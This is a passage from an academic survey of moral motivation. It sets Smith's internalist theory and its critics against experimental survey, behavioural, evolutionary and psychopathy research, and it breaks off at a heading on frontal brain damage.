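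Howard argues that convergence conflicts with another of Smith's claims. In an example from 1994, you can save either two drowning strangers or your own drowning child. Smith allowed that you have a reason to save your child that depends on the child being yours. In Howard's case, another parent arrives, each of you has one child in the water, and there is only one life preserver. Each parent has a special reason to save their own child. But Smith also held that people have reason to do what is desirable, and that what is desirable is the same for everyone. Your child's survival cannot be both more and less desirable than the other child's. If the two rescues are equally desirable, neither parent seems to have a special reason.

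Smith later explored the idea that outcomes can have value relative to a particular person, but Howard doubts that such value is properly connected to reasons for action. Howard suggests instead that fully rational people could agree about the worth of aims. Only you can have the aim "that my child is saved" in the sense in which you have it, but everyone can agree that your aim is especially worth pursuing. The same goes for the other parent's aim.

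This repair seems good, and it would also let Ana put her sick relative before strangers without claiming that the relative matters more. But it changes what convergence achieves, because both parents could be fully rational, agree about the worth of every aim, and still struggle over the life preserver.

### Shinger and Shcanlon

In 1994, Smith hoped that moral argument would lead people to agree. As people argue, they revise their beliefs about what is desirable, and if they are coherent, their desires change too. He expected the influence of religion to decline and critical thinking to improve, making people's beliefs and desires more alike. This process would end with people who are fully rational.

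Smith (2024) tests this hope on two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who are both excellent reasoners. Each studies the other's premises carefully and finds reasons that satisfy him for rejecting them. Shinger becomes a utilitarian, who wants total well-being to be as great as possible. Shcanlon becomes a contractualist, who thinks morality consists of principles that people could justify to one another. Although both have put their beliefs and desires in excellent order, they want different things.

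Perhaps one of them has started from bad premises. To say which, we need to know which premises are credible. On Smith's theory, what is desirable depends on what ideal reasoners agree about, so we cannot pick out credible premises by whether they lead to knowledge of what is desirable unless we already know who the ideal reasoners are. In 1994 he suggested that people who fail to converge are guilty of groupthink or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he could not identify either fault without assuming what ideal reasoners would want. He therefore calls his attempt to show that anything is desirable "a failure".

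The claim that fully rational people would want the same things faces a deeper problem than the lack of a proof. Coherence is a relation among a person's own attitudes, so people who start with very different attitudes can each become more coherent and still differ greatly. Someone who accepts Smith's analysis of moral judgment, but sees no source of agreement other than coherence, has reason to conclude that all moral judgments are false.

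### What an ideal agent has to want

Smith now tries to find that source in the idea of an agent, without assuming any moral beliefs at the start. He uses "agent" broadly to mean anything whose behaviour we can explain by its desires and its beliefs about how to satisfy them, including kangaroos and sharks. Only more sophisticated agents, such as adult humans, have reasons that justify what they do.

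1. Some kinds of thing have a built-in standard of success. A good parasite, for example, is one that is good at living off its host.
2. "Agent" is such a kind. An ideal agent reliably does what she has most reason to do, not only in her actual circumstances but in others she might have faced.
3. Suppose we take a Humean view, on which an ideal agent's desires are just her own desires made general, unified and coherent. Her success is then fragile. What she wants now may destroy her ability to get what she will want later, and other people may want to stop her.
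4. Her success would be more secure if every ideal agent had two strong desires, that all agents have the abilities to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires, and that she herself not interfere with anyone's use of those abilities.
5. Of two equally economical accounts of ideal agents, we should prefer the one on which they succeed more securely. Both accounts use only natural facts, so neither is more economical.
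6. We should therefore prefer the account on which all ideal agents have these two desires, whatever else they want.

Suppose Ana, at thirty, doesn't care what she will want at fifty, and is about to borrow money that would ruin her later. On the Humean account, her desires may be coherent, and if so they can't be criticized. On Smith's account, her lack of concern is a fault, which she can correct through self-control. The same applies to her brother if he is tempted to take her savings. In this way, the two desires make agents more secure even when some agents fall short of the ideal.

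The resulting convergence is much narrower than the one Smith defended in 1994. Ideal agents all want to help and not to interfere, and these desires give everyone moral reasons, including people who don't have the desires. Beyond that, ideal agents may want different things, and Smith no longer thinks this is a problem. Ana has a reason to help people who lack medicine, a reason not to interfere with anyone, and a reason to get the kitchen she wants. The argument leaves the weights of these reasons vague, so it does not determine whether she ought to give a tenth, a fifth or a hundredth. Smith suggests that people could settle such matters by agreeing on social rules, or by further philosophical reasoning that starts from the reasons to help and not to interfere instead of from Shinger's or Shcanlon's convictions.

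Most of the difficulty lies in the desires about other people. Ana is protected mainly by other people's desire not to interfere with her, and her own desire not to interfere with them adds little. An agent who took advantage of everyone else's restraint might be the most secure. Smith excludes such an agent by counting the desire not to interfere as part of the ideal for every agent, and by placing ideal agents in a world where everyone else is ideal too. This makes sense as a standard for all agents together, but someone who asks what would make her in particular a better agent could accept all of it and still see no fault in her own lack of restraint. Smith also leaves for another occasion the argument that his account is better than every alternative, not just the Humean one.

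Gert (2024), in *Moral Reasons and the Moral Problem*, describes an earlier form of the argument, in which Smith started with a requirement not to interfere with one's own rational capacities and extended it to everyone's, on the grounds that like cases should be treated alike. Gert doubts that the cases are alike, because we try to get psychological help for people who harm themselves but are angry with people who harm others.

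### Whether acting wrongly is irrational

Gert's main objection is that Smith now treats too much as required by reason. Smith once accepted that when morality conflicts with self-interest, either choice may be rational. He now defines a wrong act as one against which there is a decisive moral reason, so anyone who acts wrongly acts against the balance of reasons. But a witness who lies to protect himself, when telling the truth would save an innocent person from conviction, acts wrongly without necessarily being irrational.

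Gert traces the mistake to the idea that moral and non-moral reasons compete on a single scale. If they did, a large enough payment could make it morally permissible for a hired killer to kill someone's boss. No payment does, although the same sum could make it reasonable to endure great pain. Gert distinguishes a reason's power to justify an act, by making it rationally permissible, from its power to require the act. In his view, other people's interests can justify a sacrifice but do not rationally require it. It is therefore always rational to do what morality requires, but it may also be rational to refuse.

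If Gert is right, the coherence argument may not apply. Ana could judge that giving is morally required, and believe that a fully rational version of herself might or might not want her to give. That belief is consistent with indifference. Zangwill's mercenary, who thought his work was wrong and cared little, could then be entirely rational. Gert allows that one could modify his view to give other people's interests a slight power to require action. This would be enough for internalism, which requires only some motivation, but an internalist would need an argument for the modification.

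### What Ana actually concluded

Smith has also changed what he claims for his analysis of moral judgment. In 1994 he thought he was describing the concepts everyone uses in moral thinking, so philosophers who offered a different analysis had to be mistaken about their own judgments. He now allows that ordinary moral thinking may be more varied than he had imagined. He claims instead that moral concepts of the kind he describes are available to anyone who can grasp the basic structure of the world, including the fact that it contains agents.

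This makes the analysis easier to defend but less useful for explaining moral motivation. The original puzzle was how Ana's actual judgment could move her. Suppose she concluded only that giving would be fair, or that God commands it, and had no belief about what fully rational people would want. Smith's coherence argument then does not explain why she wants to give, even if she could have formed such a belief.

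## Checking the options against what ordinary people say

Smith once thought that his analysis described the concepts everyone uses, and his opponents make similar assumptions about ordinary people. Internalists think competent speakers will refuse to say that someone judges an act wrong if she has no inclination to avoid it, while externalists think they will say it readily. Philosophers on both sides may be biased by their own theories, so several researchers have presented such cases to people who have no theory to defend.

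### A psychopath who says he knows

In a 2002 study, Shaun Nichols described John, a psychopathic criminal of normal intelligence who feels nothing when he hurts people and has killed some for their money. John says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care if he does wrong. Nichols asked 26 undergraduates whether John really understands that hurting others is morally wrong, and 85 per cent said yes. Nichols took this as evidence against Smith's internalism.

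Other researchers could not reproduce the result. Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2015), in *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, put the same story and question to 93 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Only 48 per cent said yes, as did 50 per cent of 40 American college students. Nichols's sample was small, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large.

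Björnsson and colleagues also doubt that the story tests internalism. John may have a faint inclination to spare his victims that his greed outweighs, and that is all internalism requires. Readers who want to blame a murderer may credit him with whatever understanding blame requires. The philosopher Richard Joyce also pointed out that Nichols did not specify that John is rational in Smith's sense, so Smith could accept that John makes moral judgments.

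### Whether an unmoved person could think she ought to give

In *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?* (2013), Caj Strandberg and Fredrik Björklund tried to rule out faint inclinations to act. Their 176 participants were nearly all students, and about half had taken half a semester of philosophy. In the simplest of six stories, a woman watches a television programme about a famine in Sudan and is not motivated "to any extent" to give money. Asked whether it could be the case that she thinks she is morally required to give, 76 per cent of participants said yes.

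The other stories changed one detail, with these proportions of yes answers:

- She is mentally healthy and functions normally: 79 per cent.
- She is deeply depressed: 79 per cent.
- She is apathetic: 60 per cent.
- She is a psychopath: 42 per cent.
- She is replaced by a whole society in which nobody is ever motivated to give to the starving: 72 per cent.

If people were unconditional internalists, they would have said no to every story. If they were conditional internalists of the normal kind, they would have said no about the healthy woman and yes about the depressed one, but they gave both the same answer. Strandberg and Björklund stress that only such comparisons test conditional internalism, because a conditional internalist would expect a yes about the depressed woman anyway. A no about the psychopath might mean that people think psychopaths can't make moral judgments at all, perhaps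 because they lack empathy. Strandberg and Björklund favour this explanation because most of the participants who rejected the psychopath's judgment had never studied philosophy, and that group mostly accepted the judgments of the healthy, depressed and apathetic women.

The story about a whole society was a poor test of the community version of internalism, because people who are never moved to give to the starving might still be moved by their other moral judgments. In a follow-up study, 101 students read about a society whose members classify acts as right, wrong and required much as we do, but are never moved to do anything they call required. Eighty-one per cent said these people could really think the acts were required. Most of the students apparently did not share the doubts that supporters of the community version have about a very similar society, Anethicalia.

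These results are bad for internalists, although the word "could" makes them harder to interpret. People may take the question to be whether such a state of mind is possible at all, or only whether the woman might be in it, given what we know about her. Björnsson and colleagues point out that on the second reading, someone might say no just because the judgment seems unlikely. But that is a reason to doubt the no answers, while internalists need to explain the yes answers.

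### Understanding without believing

Björnsson and colleagues instead asked whether a particular person does make a moral judgment. In their main story, a shopper has to choose between two identical phones at the same price. If she takes the left one, $20 will go to starving children in Sudan. She thinks that not taking it would be a typical example of what she classifies as "morally wrong", but she has not the slightest impulse to take it and later feels no guilt. She lacks compassion and is strikingly egoistic. Since the left phone would cost her nothing extra, no selfish motive could be outweighing a moral one.

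Each participant answered one of three questions about the shopper, and between 79 and 86 people answered each question. Seventy-six per cent said she understands that it is wrong not to choose the left phone, but only 46 per cent said she believes it, and 49 per cent said she herself thinks so. In a Swedish sample, 77 people answered two of the questions. Sixty-two per cent said she understands this, but only 32 per cent said she herself thinks so. At least 30 per cent must therefore have said that she understands this but does not think so herself.

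Other groups read versions that gave the shopper a different reason for her choice, or no reason. The table shows how many said that she understands or believes it is wrong not to choose the phone with the donation.

| The shopper | Understands | Believes |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the colour of the other phone, struggles with herself, and later feels guilty | 85% | 80% |
| Has become listless after a personal crisis | 81% | 70% |
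| Lacks compassion and is egoistic | 76% | 46% |
| Is unmoved for no stated reason | 55% | 36% |

Björnsson and colleagues suggest that people assume by default that moral judgment comes with motivation, and make an exception when something explains why the motivation is missing. Some of the differences between neighbouring rows could be due to chance, but the overall trend fits both this suggestion and the normal version of internalism. It does not fit unconditional internalism, since 70 per cent said that the listless shopper, who is much like Ana in her depression, still believes that her choice is wrong.

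An externalist can explain the same trend. People expect birds to fly, so if they hear of a bird that has never flown, they may wonder whether it is a bird until they learn that it is a penguin or has a broken wing. Similarly, nearly everyone cares about doing right, so unexplained indifference is a reason to doubt that the shopper means what she says. Listlessness removes that reason because it explains her indifference.

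Björnsson and colleagues tried to prevent such doubts by telling participants that the shopper classifies acts just as the rest of us do, except that her classifications never influence her choices. But they put "morally wrong" in quotation marks throughout the story, which may have suggested that she was only applying a label.

Only 36 per cent said that the shopper who is unmoved for no stated reason believes her choice is wrong, whereas 79 per cent of Strandberg and Björklund's participants said that a healthy, unmoved woman could think she was required to give. These answers are compatible, because someone can doubt that this shopper has the belief and still think that an unmoved person could have it. Internalists deny that an unmoved person could have it, so Strandberg and Björklund's question is closer to the philosophical dispute.

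### Why people hesitate to say "believes"

One explanation for the gap between understanding and belief is that people want to hold wrongdoers responsible, so they resist the common excuse "she didn't understand that it was wrong". Björnsson and colleagues tested this with a woman who is trying out a rifle and could aim at a cactus. In one version she shoots a hiker instead, and in the other a parked motorcycle. If blame were the explanation, more people should have credited her with understanding when she killed someone. But 58 per cent did so in the hiker version and 62 per cent in the motorcycle version. Participants who blamed the phone shopper more also didn't tend to credit her with more understanding.

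Another explanation draws on Hare's idea that amoralists use moral words in inverted commas. People who say the shopper understands may mean only that she knows what others call wrong. Björnsson and colleagues tested this with a version in which she calls acts "morally wrong" solely because most people in her society do. The proportion who said she understands fell to 51 per cent, while the proportion who said she believes it is wrong hardly changed, at 45 per cent. They infer that saying "she believes it is wrong" is weak evidence that the speaker attributes a real moral judgment to her, and that most of those who seemed to be externalists may not be.

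The answers about what the shopper herself thinks count against this. The share who said she thinks her choice is wrong fell from 49 per cent for the callous shopper to 20 per cent for the one who copies other people's usage. If everyone who said this of the callous shopper had meant it only in inverted commas, making that meaning explicit should not have changed their answers. A substantial minority therefore seem willing to credit an unmoved person with a moral opinion of her own.

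In *Moral internalism, amoralist skepticism and the factivity effect*, Shields (2016) connects the gap to a general difference between verbs. "Knows" and "understands" are factive, so anyone who says "Jane knows that it is wrong" implies that it is wrong. "Believes" and "thinks" have no such implication. Shields observes that externalists often describe amoralists as people who know or recognise what is right, whereas internalists prefer "believes" or "judges". Both sides have assumed that the choice of verb makes no difference to whether an amoralist is possible.

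Whether people are asked about what someone "knows" or what she "thinks" makes a large difference to their answers. In Shields's main story, a shop mistakenly charges Jane $15 for headphones that cost $150. Her friend Sandy argues that it would be wrong to buy them at that price. Jane agrees, says she doesn't care at all if she does wrong, and buys them. Shields asked 93 people to rate a statement about a similar case on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Those who rated "Jane knows that she shouldn't buy the headphones" gave it an average of 6.0. The average was 2.7 among those who saw "thinks" instead of "knows".

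Shields also tested the inverted-commas explanation, using recreational marijuana and abortion to avoid parenthood. Society has no settled opinion on either act, so an amoralist who calls one of them wrong can't just be reporting what society thinks. Participants were still more willing to say that she understood the act was wrong than that she believed it was. However, Shields could use the answers of only 77 out of 400 people, because it makes little sense to ask people whether someone understands that an act is wrong unless they think it is wrong themselves.

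In another study, Shields asked whether people were using "believes" only for thoughts currently in someone's mind. In the story, Sandy takes a nap after the purchase, and 307 participants rated what she and Jane understand or believe. They were as willing to say that the sleeping Sandy believes the purchase was wrong as that she understands it. They still distinguished believing from understanding for Jane, so the distinction does not depend on whether a thought is conscious.

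Shields had more success with the idea that people associate moral belief with guilt. He told some of his 139 participants that a woman understands that what she is doing is wrong, and the others that she believes it is wrong. He then asked how bad, regretful and guilty she felt. Participants expected more guilt if she believed it. The effect was small, and it shows that people associate belief with guilt, not that they think belief without guilt is impossible.

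Philosophers usually hold that nobody can know something without believing it. If so, people who say that Jane knows she is doing wrong but does not believe it are mistaken about either her knowledge or her belief, unless they are using "believes" in a more demanding sense. Shields leaves open which of these explanations is right, and whether moral knowledge might be an exception. If people are right about what Jane knows, her case supports externalism, since she recognises that an act is wrong and is unmoved. Internalists would have to reply that people use the word "knows" too loosely.

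### Thick and thin belief

Wesley Buckwalter and John Turri think people do use "believes" in a more demanding sense, and not only when they talk about morality. In *In the Thick of Moral Motivation* (2017), they describe an earlier study about Karen, a physics student whose parents taught her that the earth is at the centre of the universe. She still accepts this, but in an exam she correctly answers that the earth revolves around the sun. Nearly half of the participants said that Karen knows that the earth revolves around the sun but doesn't believe it.

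Buckwalter and Turri distinguish two kinds of belief. A person with a thin belief only stores something as information and takes it to be true. A thick belief is a thin belief plus something more, such as being glad that it is true, endorsing it emotionally, openly affirming it, or acting on it. They asked about thick belief with "Does Michael believe that he ought to…?" and about thin belief with "At least on some level, does Michael think that he ought to…?"

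The first story adapts Michael Stocker's example of a politician who once devoted himself to helping the poor and still remembers his reasons, but no longer has any motivation to help them. The other stories followed the same pattern, except for one about a politician who had never supported the poor, included to check that participants would not say "on some level" about just anyone. Between 58 and 157 people judged each case, divided between the two questions.

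| The unmoved person | Believes | Thinks "at least on some level" |
|---|---|---|
| Politician who now cares only about family and friends | 60% | 78% |
| Politician who now cares only about getting rich | 46% | 69% |
| Politician who has always served the wealthy | 0% | 6% |
| Sandwich-shop worker who now lies about his overtime | 17% | 76% |
| The same worker, aware of no moral reason against honesty | 16% | 55% |
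| Copy editor who no longer corrects misused commas | 65% | 87% |

Buckwalter and Turri conclude that internalism is true of thick belief and externalism of thin belief, so the two sides have been talking about different things. In the case of the worker who lies, changing the question reverses the majority's answer. This result explains why philosophers on each side can find their own view obvious.

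But most participants said that the first politician and the copy editor believe they ought to act, although neither has any motivation. If "believes" refers to thick belief, these participants did not think that thick belief requires motivation. Buckwalter and Turri suggest that people may think the politician has already done his share. Helping the poor is an imperfect duty, which one can fulfil by doing enough, whereas honesty is a perfect duty, which still applies however honest one has been. This explanation is plausible, and it would make the charity stories in the other surveys poor tests of internalism. It is harder to apply to the copy editor, whose past corrections presumably do not remove the duty to make more.

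It is also unclear whether "thinks" refers to thin belief. Shields's participants were very unwilling to say that Jane thinks she shouldn't buy the headphones. The phrase "at least on some level" may therefore account for much of the difference. Buckwalter and Turri did not ask whether the lying worker is motivated to be honest "at least on some level". If he partly thinks that he ought to tell the truth, he may also be partly inclined to tell it. Asking that question too would show whether people separate thin belief from motivation or are just more willing to attribute either one when the question includes that phrase.

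Even if "believes" has both a thick and a thin sense, the original puzzle remains, as it did when Suikkanen called the word vague. If Ana has a thick belief that she ought to give, we still have to explain why her thin belief came with an inclination to act on it.

### From common usage to a necessary connection

The surveys are most relevant to internalism if it is a claim about what moral words mean, which is how Strandberg and Björklund understand it. Speakers have some authority about what their words mean, though a majority can still misdescribe its own usage or be misled by a question. If internalism is instead a claim about the nature of moral judgment, people's answers are more like their opinions about whether whales are fish. They show how people classify cases, but psychologists may find reasons to classify those cases differently.

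A strong expectation that motivation will follow judgment is therefore not enough to establish internalism. Even if every participant had denied that the phone shopper believes her choice is wrong, they might have been judging what is likely, as people do when they assume an unfamiliar bird can fly. And if people remain divided after researchers remove the ambiguities, it may be because they have different concepts of moral judgment, as Francén proposed.

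Smith's version is especially hard to test this way because it allows for irrational exceptions. He can agree with the 79 per cent who said that a healthy woman could think she was required to give but have no motivation to do so. He need only add that she is irrational in his sense, which a mentally healthy person can be. The surveys asked whether unmoved people make moral judgments, but not whether such people are irrational. A better survey would describe someone who believes that she would want to give if her desires were informed and coherent, and ask whether there is anything irrational about her indifference. If most people saw nothing irrational in it, Smith could no longer claim that his requirement is part of ordinary moral thinking.

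The survey answers also have limited bearing on the choice between expressivism and cognitivism. Most people attribute moral beliefs to a listless person, which weakens the argument for expressivism that relies on unconditional internalism. But the answers don't weaken Eggers's version of the argument, because none of the surveys tests whether moral judgments can motivate by themselves or whether beliefs can produce desires.

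The studies appeared between 2002 and 2017, and there seem to be no recent replications. The participants, mostly American internet users and Swedish students, read a few sentences about imaginary people. The answers about psychopaths are especially fragile because they depend partly on what participants assume psychopaths are like.

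## Checking the options against behaviour and psychopathy

The survey participants gave opinions about imaginary people, so their answers do not show what moves anyone to act. Díaz instead measured people's own moral beliefs and tested whether those beliefs predicted their behaviour.

His studies respond to a stalemate over invented examples. Stephen Darwall imagined Roberta, a student who sees a film about the suffering of textile workers and starts handing out leaflets for a boycott. Darwall thought her new belief about the workers moved her, but Sinhababu replied that she already wanted to relieve suffering. We can't settle this by stipulating that Roberta had no such desire, because a Humean would then doubt that she would hand out the leaflets. Examples of people who fail to act on their beliefs are also inconclusive, because another motive may have stopped them.

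Díaz thinks studying hundreds of real people helps. Some will distrust charities and others won't, so contrary motives should not hide the effect of a moral belief unless they tend to accompany that belief. Researchers can also measure people's emotions, which Humeans connect closely with desire, and compare how well belief and emotion predict action.

### Three studies of belief, emotion and action

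In the first study, 170 people on Mechanical Turk considered four pieces of official advice about COVID-19, such as avoiding close contact and washing hands often. They rated how much effort they had made to follow each one in the past week and how much they planned to make in the next. They also rated how well various statements described them, from 1 to 6. Four measured moral belief, such as "I believe we should look after those who are vulnerable". Each was paired with a statement that measured emotion, in this case "I feel admiration for people who help the weak and needy".

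In the other two studies, people made a real choice. After rating five pairs of statements about fairness, each participant received ten raffle tickets and could transfer any number to the next participant, who supposedly had none. In fact, everyone had the role of giver. The prize was £10 in one study (298 participants) and £300 in the other (294 participants).

Díaz first tested whether belief by itself predicted action. He then used multiple regression, which in effect compares people who have the same emotion score but different belief scores, and people who have the same belief score but different emotion scores. For each extra point of belief or emotion, the table shows the average change in effort (on a seven-point scale) or in the number of tickets given. Chance alone would rarely produce the results in bold.

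| Outcome | Belief, ignoring emotion | Belief, at equal emotion | Emotion, at equal belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past effort to follow COVID-19 advice | **0.49** | 0.15 | **0.38** |
| Planned effort to follow COVID-19 advice | **0.49** | −0.01 | **0.57** |
| Tickets given, £10 prize | **0.61** | **0.62** | −0.03 |
| Tickets given, £300 prize | 0.26 | −0.35 | **1.07** |

Díaz concludes that when the stakes are high, emotions that occur alongside moral beliefs explain why those beliefs seem to motivate. The £300 study supports only part of this. Emotion predicted generosity, but belief did not reliably predict it even when Díaz left emotion out of the analysis, so there was no reliable link between belief and action for emotion to explain. Only the first study, in which participants reported their own efforts, found a link that disappeared once emotion was included. The belief statements in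 that study were also less consistent with one another than the emotion statements (0.59 against 0.74 on a standard measure). When two related things both affect behaviour, regression tends to give more weight to the one measured more accurately.

That problem does not affect the £300 study, in which the two sets of statements were equally consistent. The change from belief to emotion between the two raffles is also so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the larger prize may not have caused it, because Díaz ran the raffles as separate studies with different people, whose average age was 45 in the £10 study and 30 in the £300 study. Randomly assigning people to one prize or the other would be a better test.

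### How an anti-Humean or an internalist could accept the results

An anti-Humean who follows Nagel thinks that moral beliefs motivate people by producing desires. On this view, belief might be the source of people's motivation even if it makes no difference to motivation among people with equal emotions. Similarly, turning up a thermostat warms a room by heating the radiator, but the setting makes no difference to the temperature among rooms with equally hot radiators. Díaz calls the emotions independent of belief because the two scores are not almost perfectly correlated. But the scores could pass his check even if belief accounted for nearly four-fifths of the variation in emotion, and the check can't show whether one causes the other.

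If belief affected action through emotion, it should still predict action when emotion is left out of the analysis. The £300 study is inconclusive about whether it does, because its result is compatible both with no effect and with an effect as large as the one in the £10 study.

Dancy's view that beliefs motivate without a separate desire is harder to reconcile with the £300 study. Díaz suggests that moral beliefs might have a weak motivating force of their own, which affects behaviour when only £10 is at stake but is outweighed by other motives when the prize is £300. But even a weak motive should change the decisions of some people who are nearly undecided, and the results suggest that each extra point of belief adds at most about a tenth of a ticket when emotion is held constant. Díaz also offers a Humean explanation of the £10 result. Participants had just declared their belief in fairness,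 and might have shared their tickets because they wanted to avoid contradicting themselves. Asking about their beliefs some weeks before the raffle would help to test this.

Internalists can accept the results more easily. Expressivists can say that the emotions are the moral judgments, or part of them, and that agreeing with a sentence beginning "I believe" is a poor measure of what someone judges. Other internalists can point out that their view requires only some motivation, and does not imply that people who agree more strongly with a moral claim will do more about it. Díaz also didn't ask participants whether they ought to share their tickets. Someone can believe that governments should treat everyone fairly and see nothing unfair in keeping a windfall. Díaz answers that his emotion statements were just as general. This is a good defence of his comparison between belief and emotion,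 but the studies still don't test internalism, which is about people who judge that a particular act is right.

The results also fit externalism, since externalists can treat emotions as the separate source of motivation their theory requires. The studies therefore count mainly against views that reject Humean psychology, and more against Dancy's view than Nagel's.

Brain research has not yet settled whether Nagel or the Humeans are right either. The brain's reward system seems to be both essential for normal motivation and the seat of our ultimate desires. Actions that bypass it, such as the tics of Tourette's syndrome, are poor models of moral conduct. But as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral psychology, empirical work in* (2012) points out, this evidence shows at most that a desire has to come before normal action, which anti-Humeans often accept. They deny that a desire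 has to come before the moral belief.

### Whether evolution favoured a direct connection

Suikkanen (2023), in *Normative Judgments, Motivation, and Evolution*, asks which mechanism natural selection would probably have produced to connect these judgments to motivation. He discusses judgments about what one ought to do, not just moral ones, and assumes that our ability to shape our motives through them is an adaptation. Suppose that a hunt requires some people to find the animals, others to chase them and others to release the traps. Releasing the traps is the easiest job, so everyone wants it. If the hunters can agree on who ought to do what, and their motives follow the agreement, they can hunt together successfully.

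Selection might have produced judgments that contain their own motivation, as simple expressivists and besire theorists claim. Or it might have produced judgments that directly motivate anyone with a general tendency towards coherence, as Smith thinks. Externalists add something further, such as a desire to do what one ought to do.

Biologists predict which mechanism will evolve by asking which ones were available, how much energy each would use and how reliable each would be. Some marine bacteria, for example, need to avoid oxygen. They could detect it directly, or follow the earth's magnetic field down to deeper water, which usually contains less of it. The indirect method is less reliable wherever oxygen doesn't consistently decrease with depth.

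Suikkanen thinks that the direct mechanism and the externalist one were equally available and used equal energy, so he compares their reliability. If you have scraped your neighbour's car and judge that you should admit it, doing so will cost you money and anger your neighbour. A desire to do what you should would therefore have to be strong to prevail. Natural selection would have had to make this desire strong in nearly everyone, throughout their lives, although even hunger and sexual desire vary a great deal.

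The externalist mechanism can also fail because people keep related thoughts apart. A business owner may know that her sales have fallen for three months, and that most businesses in that position fail, without concluding that hers probably will. Someone could likewise keep a judgment about what she should do apart from her general desire to do what she should. The direct mechanism does not require her to put the two together. Suikkanen adds that natural selection often favours a backup, so people may have both mechanisms. Someone who believes in the direct mechanism can accept this more easily than an externalist, who denies that judgments can motivate on their own.

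A judgment that contained its own motivation would be even more reliable. But Suikkanen thinks besires were never available, and that simple expressivism is false because depressed people can keep a judgment and lose the motivation. If expressivists answer that a disposition remains, he replies that they have separated the judgment from the motivation and so have accepted the direct mechanism.

The argument from strength seems less persuasive than the argument about keeping thoughts apart. Your wish to avoid an angry neighbour competes with a tendency towards coherence as much as it competes with a desire to do what you should, so that tendency would also have to be strong and stable in nearly everyone. Suikkanen can say that people need this tendency for other purposes anyway. An externalist can answer that people inherit only a readiness to learn to care about doing what they should, and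 that they learn to care through their upbringing.

Suikkanen claims only modest support for the direct mechanism, and this seems right. The mechanism fits conditional internalism, but it is compatible with both Smith's cognitivism and some forms of expressivism. It also doesn't link what one ought to do overall to what morality requires, so a moral cynic might automatically be motivated to do whatever she thinks she ought to do overall, but deny that moral requirements affect what that is. And the adaptation would be useful only if judgments about what one ought to do overall often prevailed over self-interest. Díaz's £300 study shows little sign of this, although his participants may never have judged that they ought to share.

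### Whether psychopaths make moral judgments

Evolution could have connected moral judgment and motivation in most people and still left exceptions. Psychopaths are the most discussed possible exceptions, because their personality disorder involves a lack of empathy and often leads to immoral behaviour. If they judge that hurting people is wrong but have no motivation at all to avoid it, they are real amoralists. The surveys showed that ordinary people disagree about whether psychopaths make such judgments, but psychologists have also tested psychopaths themselves.

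The best-known test comes from the psychologist Elliot Turiel, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes it. Children hear about an act, such as one child hitting another or a child wearing pyjamas to school. They say whether it is wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it or if it happened at another school, and why. By age four, most children treat hitting as wrong whatever the teacher says, usually because it hurts someone, but think pyjamas would be fine if the school permitted them. Turiel called the first kind of wrong moral and the second conventional.

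According to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*, James Blair gave the test in 1995 to patients in psychiatric hospitals whom the law classed as having Psychopathic Disorder. They had difficulty distinguishing moral wrongs from conventional ones. A common explanation is that psychopaths don't empathise with victims, so they don't see suffering as a reason against an act that an authority permits. But as Levy (2014) notes in *Psychopaths and blame*, the patients in this small sample tended to say that no wrong act of either kind would be acceptable, whoever allowed it. This is the opposite of the mistake we might expect, since a lack of empathy should have made them treat hitting more like wearing pyjamas, as something an authority could permit. Patients who wanted to seem reformed, however, had a reason to condemn both kinds of act.

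Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, used a forced-choice version of the test to make such strategic answers harder. They tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy and compared them with healthy people outside prison. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict their performance, but IQ and some individual features of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there is not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

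This removes much of the support that Blair's study gave to internalists who say that psychopaths don't make moral judgments. It doesn't show that psychopaths do make them, because someone who uses "wrong" in Hare's inverted-commas sense could also pass the test by sorting acts as other people would. The test also may not pick out moral judgments at all. Turiel's critics argue that people in non-Western cultures treat a much wider range of acts as moral wrongs than his definition allows.

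In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students read ten moral dilemmas and said whether an act in each was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits gave more utilitarian answers about what they would do, but not about what was acceptable. This looks like a gap between judgment and motivation, but the participants were students imagining what they would do, and someone who would do an act she finds unacceptable may still have some inclination not to.

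*Beyond Trolleyology* discusses an online study that asked some people whether they personally found an act acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggest that people high in psychopathy differ from others both in how they understand society's standards and in their own standards. The difference in their own standards matters most here, since someone who hurts others because she sees little wrong with it is not an amoralist.

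The philosopher Victor Kumar proposes to identify moral judgment without assuming either internalism or externalism. He treats it as a natural kind, a category that scientists can investigate like a species or a disease. When people judge something morally wrong, they typically regard it as serious, as wrong in other places too, and as wrong even if an authority permits it. Kumar concludes that, by this standard, psychopaths' capacity for moral judgment is impaired but not entirely absent.

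If Kumar is right, psychopaths are poor counterexamples to internalism, because a counterexample requires someone who clearly makes a moral judgment and clearly has no motivation to act on it. An internalist can say that psychopaths' moral judgment is defective along with their motivation. Even a clear case might refute only unconditional internalism, since defenders of the version limited to normal conditions can treat psychopathy as abnormal.

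Kumar nevertheless thinks psychopaths are a problem for internalism because it cannot explain their moral deficits. If psychopaths have no moral motivation, unconditional internalism implies that they make no moral judgments, not that they make them imperfectly. A lack of motivation also does not explain why someone would confuse moral wrongs with conventional ones. A lack of emotion might explain both the confusion and the missing motivation, if people need to respond to suffering in order to learn what makes harm wrong and to care about avoiding it. An externalist can accept this explanation.

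An internalist might reply that judgment and motivation come in degrees, so impaired judgment brings weaker motivation. Kumar, like Zangwill, objects that two people can fully judge that secret government surveillance is wrong even if one is an activist and the other does little about it. But an internalist could still hold that impairing the judgment tends to weaken the motivation. Kumar's objection also falls short of a counterexample, because internalism could be true without explaining everything about psychopathy. And it depends on psychopaths' judgment being impaired, which the study of prisoners makes less certain.

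### Patients with frontal brain damage

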